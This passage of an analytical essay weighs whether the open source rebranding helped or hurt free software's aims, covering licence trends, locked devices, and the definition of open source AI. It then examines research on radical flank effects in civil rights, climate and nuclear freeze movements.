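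Stallman, Raymond, Torvalds and O'Reilly all signed the reply, which used both names for the software and defended the GPL. In July, Raymond's *Who is "viral" now?* (2001) defended the licence again and pointed out that Microsoft itself shipped software under it. The camps did not always help each other so readily. Stallman began the Free Software Foundation's answer to Mundie, *The GNU General Public License Protects Software Freedoms* (2001), published the day after the speech, by objecting that Microsoft had called the GPL an open source licence. He said the GPL "was not designed for open source" and answered the charge of communism by tracing his movement's inspiration to the ideals of 1776.

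Mundie tried to use the division. In an article that month, he quoted Torvalds and the head of Caldera, a Linux company, to support his doubts that anyone could make money this way. The Register's *Microsoft co-opts Caldera, Torvalds in Shared Source offensive* (2001) noted that Torvalds had dismissed Mundie's speech as "so much crap" in the interview Mundie quoted.

Microsoft then commissioned a survey to test its arguments. Between late July and September 2001, interviewers telephoned developers, managers and other influential people in the United States, Brazil, France, Germany, Sweden and Japan to get their reactions to statements Microsoft had prepared. An internal memo on the results leaked the following year. *Microsoft Memo* (Bekker, 2002) reports its conclusion that messages criticising open source, Linux and the GPL were "NOT effective". Complaints about the "viral" GPL did little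 to turn people against the software, and some messages backfired. One intended criticism was that open source cost about as much overall as proprietary software, but 49 per cent of respondents said this made them more favourable to open source. Of those who knew of open source, 78 per cent already had a good opinion of it.

According to the memo's summary, which Raju copied to a mailing list, the samples outside the United States were "extremely small". What executives say on the telephone is also a poor guide to what their companies will buy. Still, Microsoft had good reason to hope for the opposite result. If executives had been as nervous about intellectual property as Raymond said, the "viral" message should have worked better than it did.

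Raymond could answer that by 2001 his campaign had been working to change their minds for more than three years. In his introduction to the memo, quoted in Linux Today's *Halloween VII*, he does credit the community's messages about security and cost. He adds that abstract arguments about intellectual property had worked as poorly for Microsoft as for open source. If that was also true before 1998, Stallman's arguments may have failed to win executives over, but they may not have frightened many of them away.

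### Did the new name make the difference?

Companies did take up Linux and other open source software much faster after February 1998, but they had several reasons besides the new name. Netscape's source release, which came before the name, gave reporters and executives a reason to pay attention. Investors were pouring money into internet companies, which needed large numbers of cheap servers. Linux was improving every year and ran on ordinary PC hardware. Once Oracle's database was available for Linux, companies that depended on Oracle could consider Linux for serious work. Adoption would probably have risen steeply in those years even if everyone had kept saying "free software".

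Hofmann, Riehle and colleagues (2014), in *A Dual Model of Open Source License Growth*, measured how many lines of code programmers added each month to 5,118 projects between 1995 and mid-2007. The monthly amount grew exponentially under both copyleft and permissive licences. The growth rate dropped in about February 2000 for copyleft projects and in about December 2001 for permissive ones, though the second date is uncertain by more than a year either way. Before these drops, the copyleft growth rate was about 28 per cent higher than the permissive one. Afterwards it was about 16 per cent lower, though the confidence level for that difference was only 75 per cent.

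The licences most closely tied to Stallman were therefore gaining ground during the years when his politics were supposedly doing the most harm. The figures also show no surge in 1998, although a model that allows each group only one change of pace could have missed a small one. They cover what programmers wrote, much of it as volunteers, so executives may still have been uneasy.

Several kinds of study could provide better evidence, but none seems to exist. Researchers could have surveyed similar groups of executives about free software shortly before and after the renaming. They could still give managers identical descriptions of a product, half of them headed "free software" and half "open source", but the results would reflect today's associations with those terms. They could also compare adoption across languages. French and Dutch have separate words for "free of charge" and "at liberty",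 so their names for free software keep the moral claim without the confusion over price. If French and Dutch companies had adopted the software noticeably sooner than similar companies in English-speaking countries, that would point to the confusion that Peterson worried about. If they had been just as slow, Raymond's explanation would look somewhat better.

The closest substitute is a set of interviews from 2005. For *Idealism vs. Pragmatism*, Ven and Verelst (2006) asked staff at ten Belgian organisations, with between 11 and 4,423 employees, why they had adopted open source server software. All ten mentioned the low or non-existent licence fees, and nine called Linux mature and very reliable. Beliefs about software freedom or open source had a significant influence at only three, each with fewer than 50 employees, and all three cases favoured the software. One manager would not even install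 a proprietary printer driver. An earlier American study by Joel West and Jason Dedrick, of organisations averaging nearly 42,000 employees, had also found that enthusiasts could get open source considered, but that organisations made the decision on cost, reliability and functionality. West and Dedrick's later paper, *Scope and Timing of Deployment* (2006), again found that Linux's open source origins were not its main appeal to the organisations.

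This suggests that most buyers cared little about the ideology either way. But the Belgian study included only organisations that had adopted the software, so it would have missed any that ideology had put off. The interviews also took place seven years after the renaming, when large vendors were already backing Linux, and a manager who had thought in 1997 that free software sounded like communism might well have forgotten.

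Some companies did hold back over intellectual property. Techdirt's *Why Is Microsoft Using Patent FUD Against Linux?* describes a study that found the main obstacle to adopting open source was fear of infringing patents or copyrights. But a company could fear a lawsuit from Microsoft whatever it thought of Stallman, and permissively licensed code would carry much the same patent risk.

Raymond's claim is plausible for some executives, and the new name probably made first conversations with them easier. But the evidence for "tremendous damage" is mostly his own testimony.

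### Why companies avoid copyleft

There is better evidence that companies dislike the absolutists' licence. In *The decline of GPL?*, Bacon (2017) recalls a meeting of open source executives about four years earlier, at which about ten groups each had to recommend a licence for a real project. Every group chose a permissive one. The executives already worked in open source, so the word "free" presumably no longer put them off.

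Jono Bacon, a consultant who supports the GPL and the foundation, offers two explanations. Copyleft does not suit many companies' business models, and he suspects that companies are also uneasy with a licence so closely tied to an organisation that leaves little room for compromise. The foundation has refused to call several Linux distributions free because they contain small pieces of proprietary firmware, and a company might doubt that it could ever meet that standard. Raymond made the same argument about the name "free software".

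Bradley Kuhn, who works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, disagreed in a comment beneath the article. He argued that companies and trade associations were pressing developers to avoid copyleft so that they could make the code proprietary later, and that employers increasingly chose the licence. Bacon replied that he had seen no evidence of concerted pressure, though he agreed that whoever pays for the work usually picks the licence. Neither had systematic data. On either account, companies avoid copyleft largely because of what it requires of them, and a more diplomatic foundation would not have changed that.

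*Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026), a study of code copied between projects, found that code under permissive licences was more likely to be reused, while the results for copyleft were mixed.

### The falling share of copyleft

The most cited figures come from Black Duck, a company that tracked open source code. RedMonk compared Black Duck's samples from January 2010 and early 2017.

| Licence | January 2010 | Early 2017 |
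|---|---|---|
| GPL version 2 | 46% | 19% |
| MIT | 8% | 29% |
| Apache 2.0 | 5% | 15% |

The first row exaggerates the decline because some projects had moved to version 3 of the GPL, which the foundation published in 2007. Henrik Ingo, a reader of RedMonk's article, pointed out that the two versions should be counted together, but added that their combined share had still clearly fallen.

In March 2026 RedMonk estimated that permissive licences became the majority sometime between 2014 and 2017. In its data from the code-hosting site GitHub, their share reached 82 per cent in 2022 and fell to 73 per cent in 2025. The fall may not be the start of a return to copyleft, because the GitHub sample shrank sharply after 2022 and a separate collection of software packages shows no such change.

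These numbers depend heavily on which projects the researchers count. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) examined 131 million projects in *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* and found that 83 per cent had no licence. About 15 per cent of the licensed projects had used copyleft, compared with under 6 per cent in an earlier study of five package collections. Some licences are also defaults rather than deliberate choices. The setup command for npm, the largest collection of JavaScript packages, used to fill in a permissive licence called ISC, and RedMonk found ISC 31 times as common in its package data as on GitHub. The direction of the trend is still fairly clear, because Jahanshahi and colleagues also found that new projects have chosen copyleft less and less often.

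The number of GPL projects may have grown even as their share fell, so the falling share doesn't show that copyleft had been holding open source back or that developers dropped it when they could. If 46 of 100 projects use the GPL, and some years later 19 per cent of 1,000 do, the number of GPL projects has grown from 46 to 190. The totals of 100 and 1,000 are invented, but open source did grow enormously over the period.

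Jahanshahi and colleagues found that only about 8 per cent of copyleft projects later changed their type of licence, compared with roughly a quarter of those with weaker forms of copyleft. They take this as a sign of commitment, but it may also reflect the difficulty of changing, because a project with hundreds of contributors may need permission from all of them. Either way, copyleft's share fell mainly because new projects used other licences.

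Many of the newcomers were writing a different kind of software. Programmers who build a small library into their products find it more useful under a permissive licence, while the makers of a complete application or an operating system have more reason to stop a competitor from selling a closed version. Surveys usually count each project once, so a JavaScript package of a dozen lines counts as much as Linux.

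The effects of changing a project's licence differ by programming language. Jahanshahi and colleagues compared about 23,600 projects in the year after they adopted their first licence and the year after they adopted their last. C and C++ projects that went from restrictive to permissive licences tended to become less active than those that went the other way, while Python projects that made the same change tended to grow more. Copyleft therefore does not seem to be simply a burden, since dropping it should then have helped both groups. The differences are small compared with the effects of everything else on a project, since the statistical model explained at most 9 per cent of the variation in any outcome.

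The timing also counts against the idea that copyleft burdened open source in general. RedMonk reported in 2017 that more than two thirds of projects had used the GPL for much of the previous decade. Large companies came to use Linux routinely in those years, so copyleft can't have been much of an obstacle to companies that only wanted to use the software. It put off companies that wanted to build proprietary products from the code, but they could take permissively licensed code instead and still call it open source. Copyleft's unpopularity therefore mostly hurt the free software camp, which had wanted those companies to share their improvements.

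## Did open source's success serve free software's own aims?

Stallman grants that open source persuaded many businesses and individuals to use free programs, and even to write them, but he complains that it gave them only practical reasons. Tens of millions of people use free software, he writes, and most of them have never heard of the movement's ethical reasons for developing it. He argues that sooner or later a company will offer them a more convenient proprietary program, perhaps at no charge, and they will turn it down only if they have learned to value freedom for its own sake.

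Stallman thinks the new name made that lesson harder to teach. He calls "free" and "open" "rivals for mindshare", because most people see them as the same kind of idea and have room for only one. Someone used to talking about open source may never notice that the free software movement wants something else. He therefore advises activists not to work on anything labeled "open", even if the work is good in itself. He also thinks the habit of not mentioning freedom has changed the software. Nearly all GNU/Linux distributions now add proprietary packages and present them as an advantage.

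Stallman's argument combines two kinds of harm, dilution and displacement. A term is diluted when it loses its meaning, as when a phone maker publishes half of its code and advertises an "open source phone". Displacement happens when a partial win removes the pressure for the full one. For example, the phone maker might publish all its code but block modified versions, and this might satisfy customers who would otherwise have demanded control. Displacement is much harder to show, because it depends on what those customers would have done otherwise.

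### Locked devices and GPL version 3

TiVo sold digital video recorders that ran Linux. The company published the source code, as the GPL required, but the recorders would run only software signed with TiVo's secret key, so owners could not run versions they had modified. Free software advocates named this practice "tivoization".

The Free Software Foundation responded in version 3 of the GPL, published in June 2007. It requires a company that sells a consumer device containing GPL software to give buyers whatever they need to install a modified version, including any keys, but Linux stayed on version 2.

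Ten of the kernel's maintainers had set out their objections in *Kernel developers' position on GPLv3* (Bottomley, Chehab and colleagues, 2006) while the foundation was still drafting the licence. They wrote that version 2 had no problem serious enough to need fixing. They feared that the draft's patent clause would scare off corporate contributors, and that a second version of the licence would split the body of code that Linux distributions combine. They also objected to the foundation using other people's contributions for its own "political ends".

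Part of their case was about freedom, however. The maintainers found media companies' use of such locks "deeply disturbing", but they would not accept any licence that limited what anyone, including manufacturers, could do with the software. The foundation wanted to protect the person who bought the recorder, even if that meant restricting the company that built it.

The maintainers would have had difficulty changing the licence even if they had wanted to. Szmidt (2006) pointed out on a Free Software Foundation Europe mailing list that Linux was licensed under version 2 of the GPL only, so a change needed written permission from everyone who had contributed a legally significant amount of code.

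The argument has continued in court. The Software Freedom Conservancy sued the television maker Vizio in 2021 to obtain the source code of the GPL software in its televisions. According to Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, the complaint notes that Vizio earns far more from advertising and customer data than from selling televisions. It also describes what owners could do with the code, such as keeping old models working and removing the features that monitor their viewing. Corbet points out that owners could do none of this unless the television ran their modified software.

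In December 2025 the judge ruled that version 2 does not oblige Vizio to let people reinstall modified software and have the television keep working properly. Torvalds welcomed the ruling in *GPLv2 affirmation…* (2025), writing that the kernel's licence applies to the code and gives nobody a claim on the device that runs it. The Software Freedom Conservancy replied that people were exaggerating the ruling, and that it would go on arguing that users are owed the installation scripts. The case was still awaiting trial in June 2026, as Washington (2026) reported in *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard…*

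A Vizio owner who cannot remove the monitoring features from a television that runs free software has little of the freedom Stallman meant. Open source's success clearly did not bring that freedom, but it is less clear that the success prevented it. Torvalds had never made a stronger demand, so he had none to drop after 1998. Corbet argues that if the kernel had adopted version 3 of the GPL, much of the industry built around Linux might have moved to something else, and "a kernel that is not used provides no freedom at all". Apple's switch from GCC to Clang, after GCC adopted version 3, suggests that the fear was realistic. Makers of locked televisions could have used a BSD kernel instead and published no source code.

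### Online services

A cloud provider can keep its changes to GPL software private, because running a program on its own servers does not count as distributing it. Its customers are in a weaker position than TiVo owners, who at least received the code.

This mattered more as software moved online. Muselli, O'Neil and colleagues (2024), in *Subverting or preserving the institution*, date cloud computing from 2006 and observe that the companies selling it adopted the language of open source while offering closed services. They analysed 155 talks from three European open source conferences held in 2019, and summaries of 1,087 presentations at two of them. Employees of large firms, and of foundations that represent groups of companies, described open source very differently from employees of small firms and charitable foundations. They disagreed about business models and about what companies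 owe to the communities that write the code. The study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether opinion had shifted since 1998, but it does show that people still disagreed about what "open source" meant after the term had spread.

Smajda (2011), in *The Moral Field of Computing*, had found much the same among developers. Some saw open source as a way to work together free of business influence, while others saw it as a more efficient method that was bound to win in the market. Both groups argued about it in moral terms. Many who joined open source later evidently did talk about ethics, though Stallman is right that its founders kept quiet on the subject.

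The online services episode is weak evidence against open source in particular. The Free Software Foundation released its remedy, the AGPL, as a separate licence in November 2007 and left the ordinary GPL unchanged. A company could therefore build a closed service on GPL programs whether their authors called them free or open. The AGPL is also only a partial remedy. It entitles customers to the source, so they can run their own copy elsewhere, but they cannot change the copy on the company's server, which holds their data.

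Open source did affect who complained about the cloud providers. Elastic and Redis fought them to defend their own revenue, not to give customers control over the services they used. Stallman would have expected this, since cheap and reliable services meet all of open source's aims. But customers who had never been asked to care about control might not have demanded it even if the movement had kept the name "free software".

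### The dispute over open source AI

The Open Source Definition requires the source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. That form is hard to identify for an AI model. Developers write code that trains the model on a large dataset, and training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Someone with only the weights can run the model and adjust it with further training. They would also need the training code and the data to find out what the model learned from or to rebuild it differently.

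The Open Source Initiative approved a definition of open source AI in October 2024. According to the initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), the definition requires developers to release the weights, the code that built and trained the system, and the code that assembled the dataset. They must also release the training data or, where they cannot distribute it, enough information for others to reproduce it. The initiative had practical reasons for this exception. Patients may agree to let a medical model learn from their records but not to have them published. European copyright law lets developers train on some protected works but does not let them redistribute those works.

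The Free Software Foundation took a stricter view that month. It said in a preliminary statement, summarised in its *Free Software Supporter* (2024), that a machine learning application is free only if its training data also respects the four freedoms. In slides for FOSDEM, a developers' conference in Brussels, it wrote "We should not lower standards" and added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. In April 2026 it also criticised "responsible AI" licences, which forbid harmful uses such as surveillance, as unethical and nonfree, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses…*.

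For 26 years the two camps had accepted nearly the same programs for different reasons, but now they disagreed about what qualified. Bradley Kuhn, the copyleft advocate who had argued with Bacon, described the change in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (Kühn, 2024). He had always been able to tell people that anything the Open Source Initiative called open source gave them all the rights they deserved, but he no longer could. In his account, the initiative saw no point in a definition that no existing AI system could meet, and this view favoured the companies that already had systems to sell. He expected the standard to be very hard to tighten once companies relied on it.

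Kuhn regarded freely licensed training data as the ideal, but he was not sure what the right standard was. He thought it would take at least a decade to settle, and he wanted the initiative to reissue its text as recommendations. The original definition had been easier to write because people had already been using and discussing free programs for many years. Debian, which had supplied the text of that definition, was also divided about AI. A 2025 proposal to Debian's developers set a test that some models meeting the initiative's definition would fail.

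Many companies ignored both standards. Perens told FOSS Force (2025) that the initiative had hoped to reduce "openwashing", the practice of calling something open source when it isn't, but that it was still the main problem a year later. He said most AI vendors, most obviously Meta, had not accepted the initiative's authority. Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry body OpenUK, said her organisation avoided the term "open source AI" wherever it could. The initiative acknowledges that many people use the term for models whose developers release only the weights.

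On 1 December 2026 the Open Source Initiative's website still listed version 1.0 of its AI definition, though the initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) had announced in November that it had held the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), which the initiative published in August, reported that five of the ten most used models in a survey by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, carried a licence the initiative had approved. It added that this did not mean they met the AI definition, since a developer can put an approved licence on the weights and keep the data and training code private. Stasenko's *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (2026), in a report for OpenUK, went further and said that open source AI does not exist in the sense that open source software does.

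This is good evidence that vendors use the term in a diluted sense. Whether the official definition is also diluted depends on whether users need the training data to control a model, which Kuhn himself left open. The European Union's AI Act also gives companies a legal reason to claim the label, because it exempts open source AI from some of its duties. The term "free" would probably have been no harder to dilute, since companies already call a chatbot free to mean that it costs nothing.

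For ordinary software, "open source" has kept much more of its meaning. Elastic and Redis changed their licences to get the label back, which would have been pointless if any company could use it unchallenged.

The AI debate also supports Stallman's point about mindshare. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a statement in favour of releasing model weights, credits "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s with challenging companies' tight control of code. Nobody used "open source" for software in that way until 1998, and the best-known person who fits the description is Stallman, who rejects the term. The open source camp now gets credit for his early work as well as the use of his code.

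### Would moral argument alone have done better?

The pragmatists mainly reply by pointing to open source's scale. All Things Open, a site for open source developers, cites a Harvard Business School estimate that values open source software at $8.8 trillion, roughly what the companies that use it would spend if each had to replace the code itself. That figure includes GNU programs and much else that programmers would have written without Raymond's campaign, and it measures companies' savings rather than users' freedom. Still, it is hard to believe that an appeal to conscience would have led Oracle and IBM to support Linux.

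The larger stock of code also serves Stallman's aims directly. Someone who refuses proprietary software on principle has far more to choose from than in 1997, and companies that do not share the principle paid for much of that software. The freedom to change a program is worth more when there are good programs to change. Stallman accepts that keeping quiet about ethics can help to some extent, but he thinks the movement has done it far too much.

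Stallman's prediction that users would switch back to proprietary software has come partly true. Companies have generally kept Linux on their servers, and free software became the foundation of much of the industry he wanted it to replace. But companies and their customers have accepted proprietary products built on free code, including locked phones and televisions and closed online services.

This counts as displacement only if many of those users would have demanded more had open source not satisfied them. The evidence is mostly against that. The Belgian organisations that adopted open source did so mainly because it was cheap and reliable, so without it they would more likely have bought proprietary software than joined a campaign against it. Some developers also still cared about the principle. Four years after the renaming, a third of those on SourceForge gave the belief that source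 code should be open as a reason for contributing.

Displacement is more plausible among the people who run large projects. By 2006 the kernel's maintainers relied on companies for much of their code, and they cited the risk of losing those companies as a reason to reject stronger license terms. They still remembered users' freedom, contrary to what Stallman's argument would suggest, but the success of Linux had given them more to lose by insisting on it.

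## What does research on other divided movements show?

Free software is a single case, and we can't test what would have happened in the 1990s without Stallman. Social scientists have studied whether radicals help moderates in the civil rights, animal rights, climate and nuclear disarmament movements. For some of these, they could compare many cases or run experiments. Their best evidence is that a radical group can make a moderate group slightly more popular, mainly by using tactics that people dislike. They have found much less evidence that radical demands have the same effect, or that the extra popularity gets moderates what they want.

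### Contrast and guilt by association

Besides the positive radical flank effect, in which moderates gain support because of a movement's radicals, researchers describe a negative one, in which they lose it. People may judge the moderates by comparison with the radicals, so that a group that organises petitions looks sensible to someone who has just read about activists throwing stones. Psychologists call this contrast, and it would produce the positive effect. The negative effect would follow if people judge the movement as a whole and their dislike of the stone-throwers spreads to the petitioners, which is known as assimilation, or guilt by association. Raymond was describing assimilation when he complained about the name "free software".

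Both reactions can occur in the same audience, and a survey will then measure only the difference between them. Radicals can also change the moderates' prospects without changing anyone's opinion of them. A government in a crisis may make a deal with the moderates to isolate the radicals, or it may crack down on both. *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024), a student thesis on the civil rights movement, summarises the conditions under which a researcher named Gupta proposed that radicals help moderates. Outsiders have to notice that the movement is divided, and the moderates have to be able and willing to set themselves apart. The government or company under pressure must also feel vulnerable enough to concede something, and the concession must not harm it too much.

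Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, found that researchers use "radical" to describe three different things: a group's methods, the amount of change it wants, and its unwillingness to compromise. Stallman was radical in refusing to compromise, while a pause in AI development is radical in the amount of change it demands. Most of the best studies, however, are about radical methods, specifically violence and disruption.

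### Donations to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s, in work on the American civil rights movement. Many people believed that militant Black activists had provoked a white backlash that hurt the whole movement. Morgan (1990), reviewing Haines's book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, explains that Haines tested this by collecting figures on the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970. This included money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. He ranked the organisations from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical.

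The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, the money going to SNCC and to the Congress of Racial Equality, the next most radical group, generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding, and he argued that they had helped the moderates win legislation in a similar way. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 met demands that the moderate groups had been making for years, and Congress passed them during a racial crisis in which many Black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods.

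Morgan recommends the book but points out that 46 per cent of the income figures are missing or estimated. Haines also relies on the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers as examples of radicals who made moderates more acceptable, yet neither group is among the seven. The pattern has other explanations too. White sympathy for civil rights may have grown for reasons unconnected with the militants, and some donors would have preferred the moderates anyway. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s tended to go to established organisations working in education and law, as one might expect of a large foundation even without the riots.

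Funding is also only a means to a movement's goals. Chenoweth and Schock contrast Haines's result with Omar Wasow's work on thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s. Wasow found that voters near violent protests turned towards the Republicans, while nonviolent protests moved voters towards the Democrats. If both findings are right, militancy may have helped moderate organisations raise funds while driving voters away from their political allies.

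### Do radicals help moderates win?

Chenoweth and Schock studied the outcomes of 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. They checked whether an armed group was fighting in the same country at the same time, either as part of the movement or separately. They counted a campaign as a success only if it achieved all its stated aims within a year of its peak and probably made the difference to the outcome.

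Of the 48 campaigns with an armed flank, 22 succeeded, or 46 per cent. Of the 58 without one, 35 succeeded, or 60 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant, even when Chenoweth and Schock allowed for factors such as how democratic the country was. "No general effect" is a fair summary, but the sample is small. By a rough calculation of the margin of error, the success rate with an armed flank could be anywhere from 33 percentage points lower to 4 points higher than without one. The data are therefore much stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a large harm.

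Chenoweth and Schock also found that armed flanks may hurt campaigns indirectly, by keeping people at home. Campaigns with an armed flank drew about 50,000 people at their peak, against about 100,000 for the others in countries of the same size, and larger campaigns succeeded more often. But it could also be that some activists take up arms because a peaceful campaign has failed to draw a crowd. In four cases they examined more closely, armed groups did mainly harm in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa in the 1950s, and some good and some harm in the Philippines in the 1980s and in the later campaign against apartheid. In a later review, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2023) judged that organised armed violence appears to lower a nonviolent movement's chances, while riots and other unarmed violence have less clear effects.

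A dispute about licences or a call to stop training AI models is very different from armed rebellion. An older study by William Gamson looked at closer cases, a random sample of 53 American protest and reform groups from 1800 to 1945. According to Chenoweth and Schock, he found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant group was pursuing the same interests.

### Experiments on tactics and demands

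In historical cases, it is hard to tell whether radicals caused the moderates' success or just appeared alongside it. Some activists turn to radical tactics because a moderate group is attracting all the support. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) avoided this problem by controlling what people read in two online experiments with a total of 2,772 Americans.

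In the first, 1,116 people read one of four descriptions of an animal rights group. The group's agenda was either to improve factory farms and persuade Americans to eat less meat, or to end all human use of animals. Its tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocking traffic, dousing streets and delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group, which held demonstrations against cruelty to farm animals, and said how much they supported this second group.

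The second experiment did the same for the climate movement with 1,656 people. The radical agenda was to stop using all fossil fuels within a year, while the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years. The radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

The table gives average support for the second, moderate group in each condition.

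| What people had read about the first group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.80 |

With the two agendas combined, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the second. Because the experiments used different scales, the gains can be compared by dividing each by the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how widely they vary. The standard deviations were about 1.70 and 27.8, so the gains were 0.24 ÷ 1.70 and 3.84 ÷ 27.8, or about 0.14 standard deviations each, which is a small effect. If one person were picked at random from those who read about radical tactics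 and one from those who did not, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the tactics had no effect.

The results look like a contrast effect. After reading about radical tactics, people rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical and identified with the group more, although its description had not changed. In the climate experiment, they were also more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

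A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. In the first, it made people identify with them a little more, and in the second, it had no significant effect on any measure. This matters for the comparison with software and AI because the absolutists there stand out for what they demand. But the first experiment doesn't rule out an effect on support. Among its participants who read about peaceful tactics, support for the moderates was 0.22 points higher when the other group's agenda was radical. That difference is nearly as large as the overall effect of radical tactics, but it comes from only about half the participants and could easily be chance. In the climate experiment, the same gap was much smaller, about 0.06 standard deviations. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders pay more attention to what activists do than to what they say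 in their mission statements.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. A radical agenda reduced support for its group even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, without significantly raising support for the moderates. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) likewise concluded in *The Activist's Dilemma* that extreme protest reduces popular support for the movements that engage in it. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, though, the damage did not spread to the wider cause. Reading about radical tactics made people neither more nor less willing to eat less meat or support climate policies.

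The study's design probably made participants more likely to contrast the two groups. They read about both within minutes. If weeks had passed, they might have remembered only that animal rights activists throw blood, and held it against the second group. They also didn't hear from anyone with an interest in confusing the two groups, such as an industry lobbyist or a hostile politician. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

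Every participant also read about two groups, so the experiments show how views of the moderates change when the other group is radical rather than moderate, but not how people view the moderates when there is no other group. The experiments also measured the opinions of the general public, while a company deciding whether to adopt Linux, or a lawmaker deciding whether to regulate AI, has other things to consider.

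### Later tests

Other researchers have since found positive effects, though less consistently. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) had people read invented newspaper articles about protests that were wholly peaceful, wholly violent, or peaceful with a violent flank. The violent flank increased support for the moderates among 485 people who read about a British campaign against cuts to sustainable catering at a university. It instead reduced support for the radicals among 455 people who read about an American campaign against fracking. In this second study, people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics.

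Researchers have also tested the effect outside an experiment, using a real protest. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a research organisation, knew the dates beforehand and surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Support tended to rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more.

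The UN climate conference COP27 took place during the same fortnight and could have raised support for any climate group. Social Change Lab replies that, if news of the conference explained the link, support for climate policies should also have risen more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for those policies did rise overall, probably because of the conference, but it rose slightly less among these people, if anything, and the difference was not statistically significant. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, since the survey had no comparison group that missed the protests. It also asked about both organisations together, which may have encouraged people to contrast them, as the experiments did. If the finding is right, the protesters' publicity seems to have helped Friends of the Earth but not the policies that both groups wanted.

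The effect may depend on how the moderates respond to the radicals. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, described in *They're going too far*, a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. Endorsing those actions gained them nothing. *Are You One of Those Women?* (McCammon, Bergner and Arch, 2015) describes something similar in Texas, where women's organisations campaigned from the late 1950s for an equal rights amendment to the state constitution. Open conflict within the movement helped the moderates because they could tell politicians that they were not like the radicals.

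Open source's founders also distanced themselves from Stallman, by presenting their new name as free of ideology. These two studies suggest that this could have turned him from a liability into an advantage, if executives knew of both camps and could tell them apart. Microsoft's early attacks showed that people with a motive to conflate the two camps could do so for years.

### The nuclear freeze

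The US campaign for a nuclear freeze shows what can happen to a demand for a halt once it becomes popular. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, spoke to an alliance of peace groups whose main members were already calling on the United States to unilaterally stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* (Wittner, 2010) reports that she told them most Americans would agree with them if the halt also applied to the Soviet Union. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which four organisations published the following April, asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Both would keep their existing weapons, and deep reductions could come later.

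The demand was therefore a compromise from the start. Meyer (2012), in *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?*, describes the freeze's supporters as a coalition of radical pacifists and arms control advocates who were out of power. The organisers put their headquarters in St. Louis, away from the established East Coast peace groups, to appeal to the political mainstream. The appeal worked, and about a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that had it on the ballot.

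President Reagan tried to discredit the freeze campaign by association, telling reporters in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate it. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee answered that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet control. In 1983 polls, an average of 72 per cent of Americans favoured the freeze, almost the same as in 1982. Support probably held up partly because the freeze would have bound the Soviet Union too, which made it hard to portray as pro-Soviet.

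Congress did more to weaken it. The campaign had planned to spend several years building support before proposing a law. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) recounts that members of Congress introduced their own resolutions in 1982, leaving the campaign little choice but to go along. The House passed an amended, non-binding version on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The text asked negotiators to pursue an immediate freeze but also to decide "when and how" to achieve one, and, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), it left out submarines. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that Reagan's supporters had added a clause cancelling any freeze that did not lead to reductions within a set time. Reagan welcomed the change the next day in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1983), but called the rest of the resolution too inconsistent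 to interpret. The Senate rejected a similar resolution.

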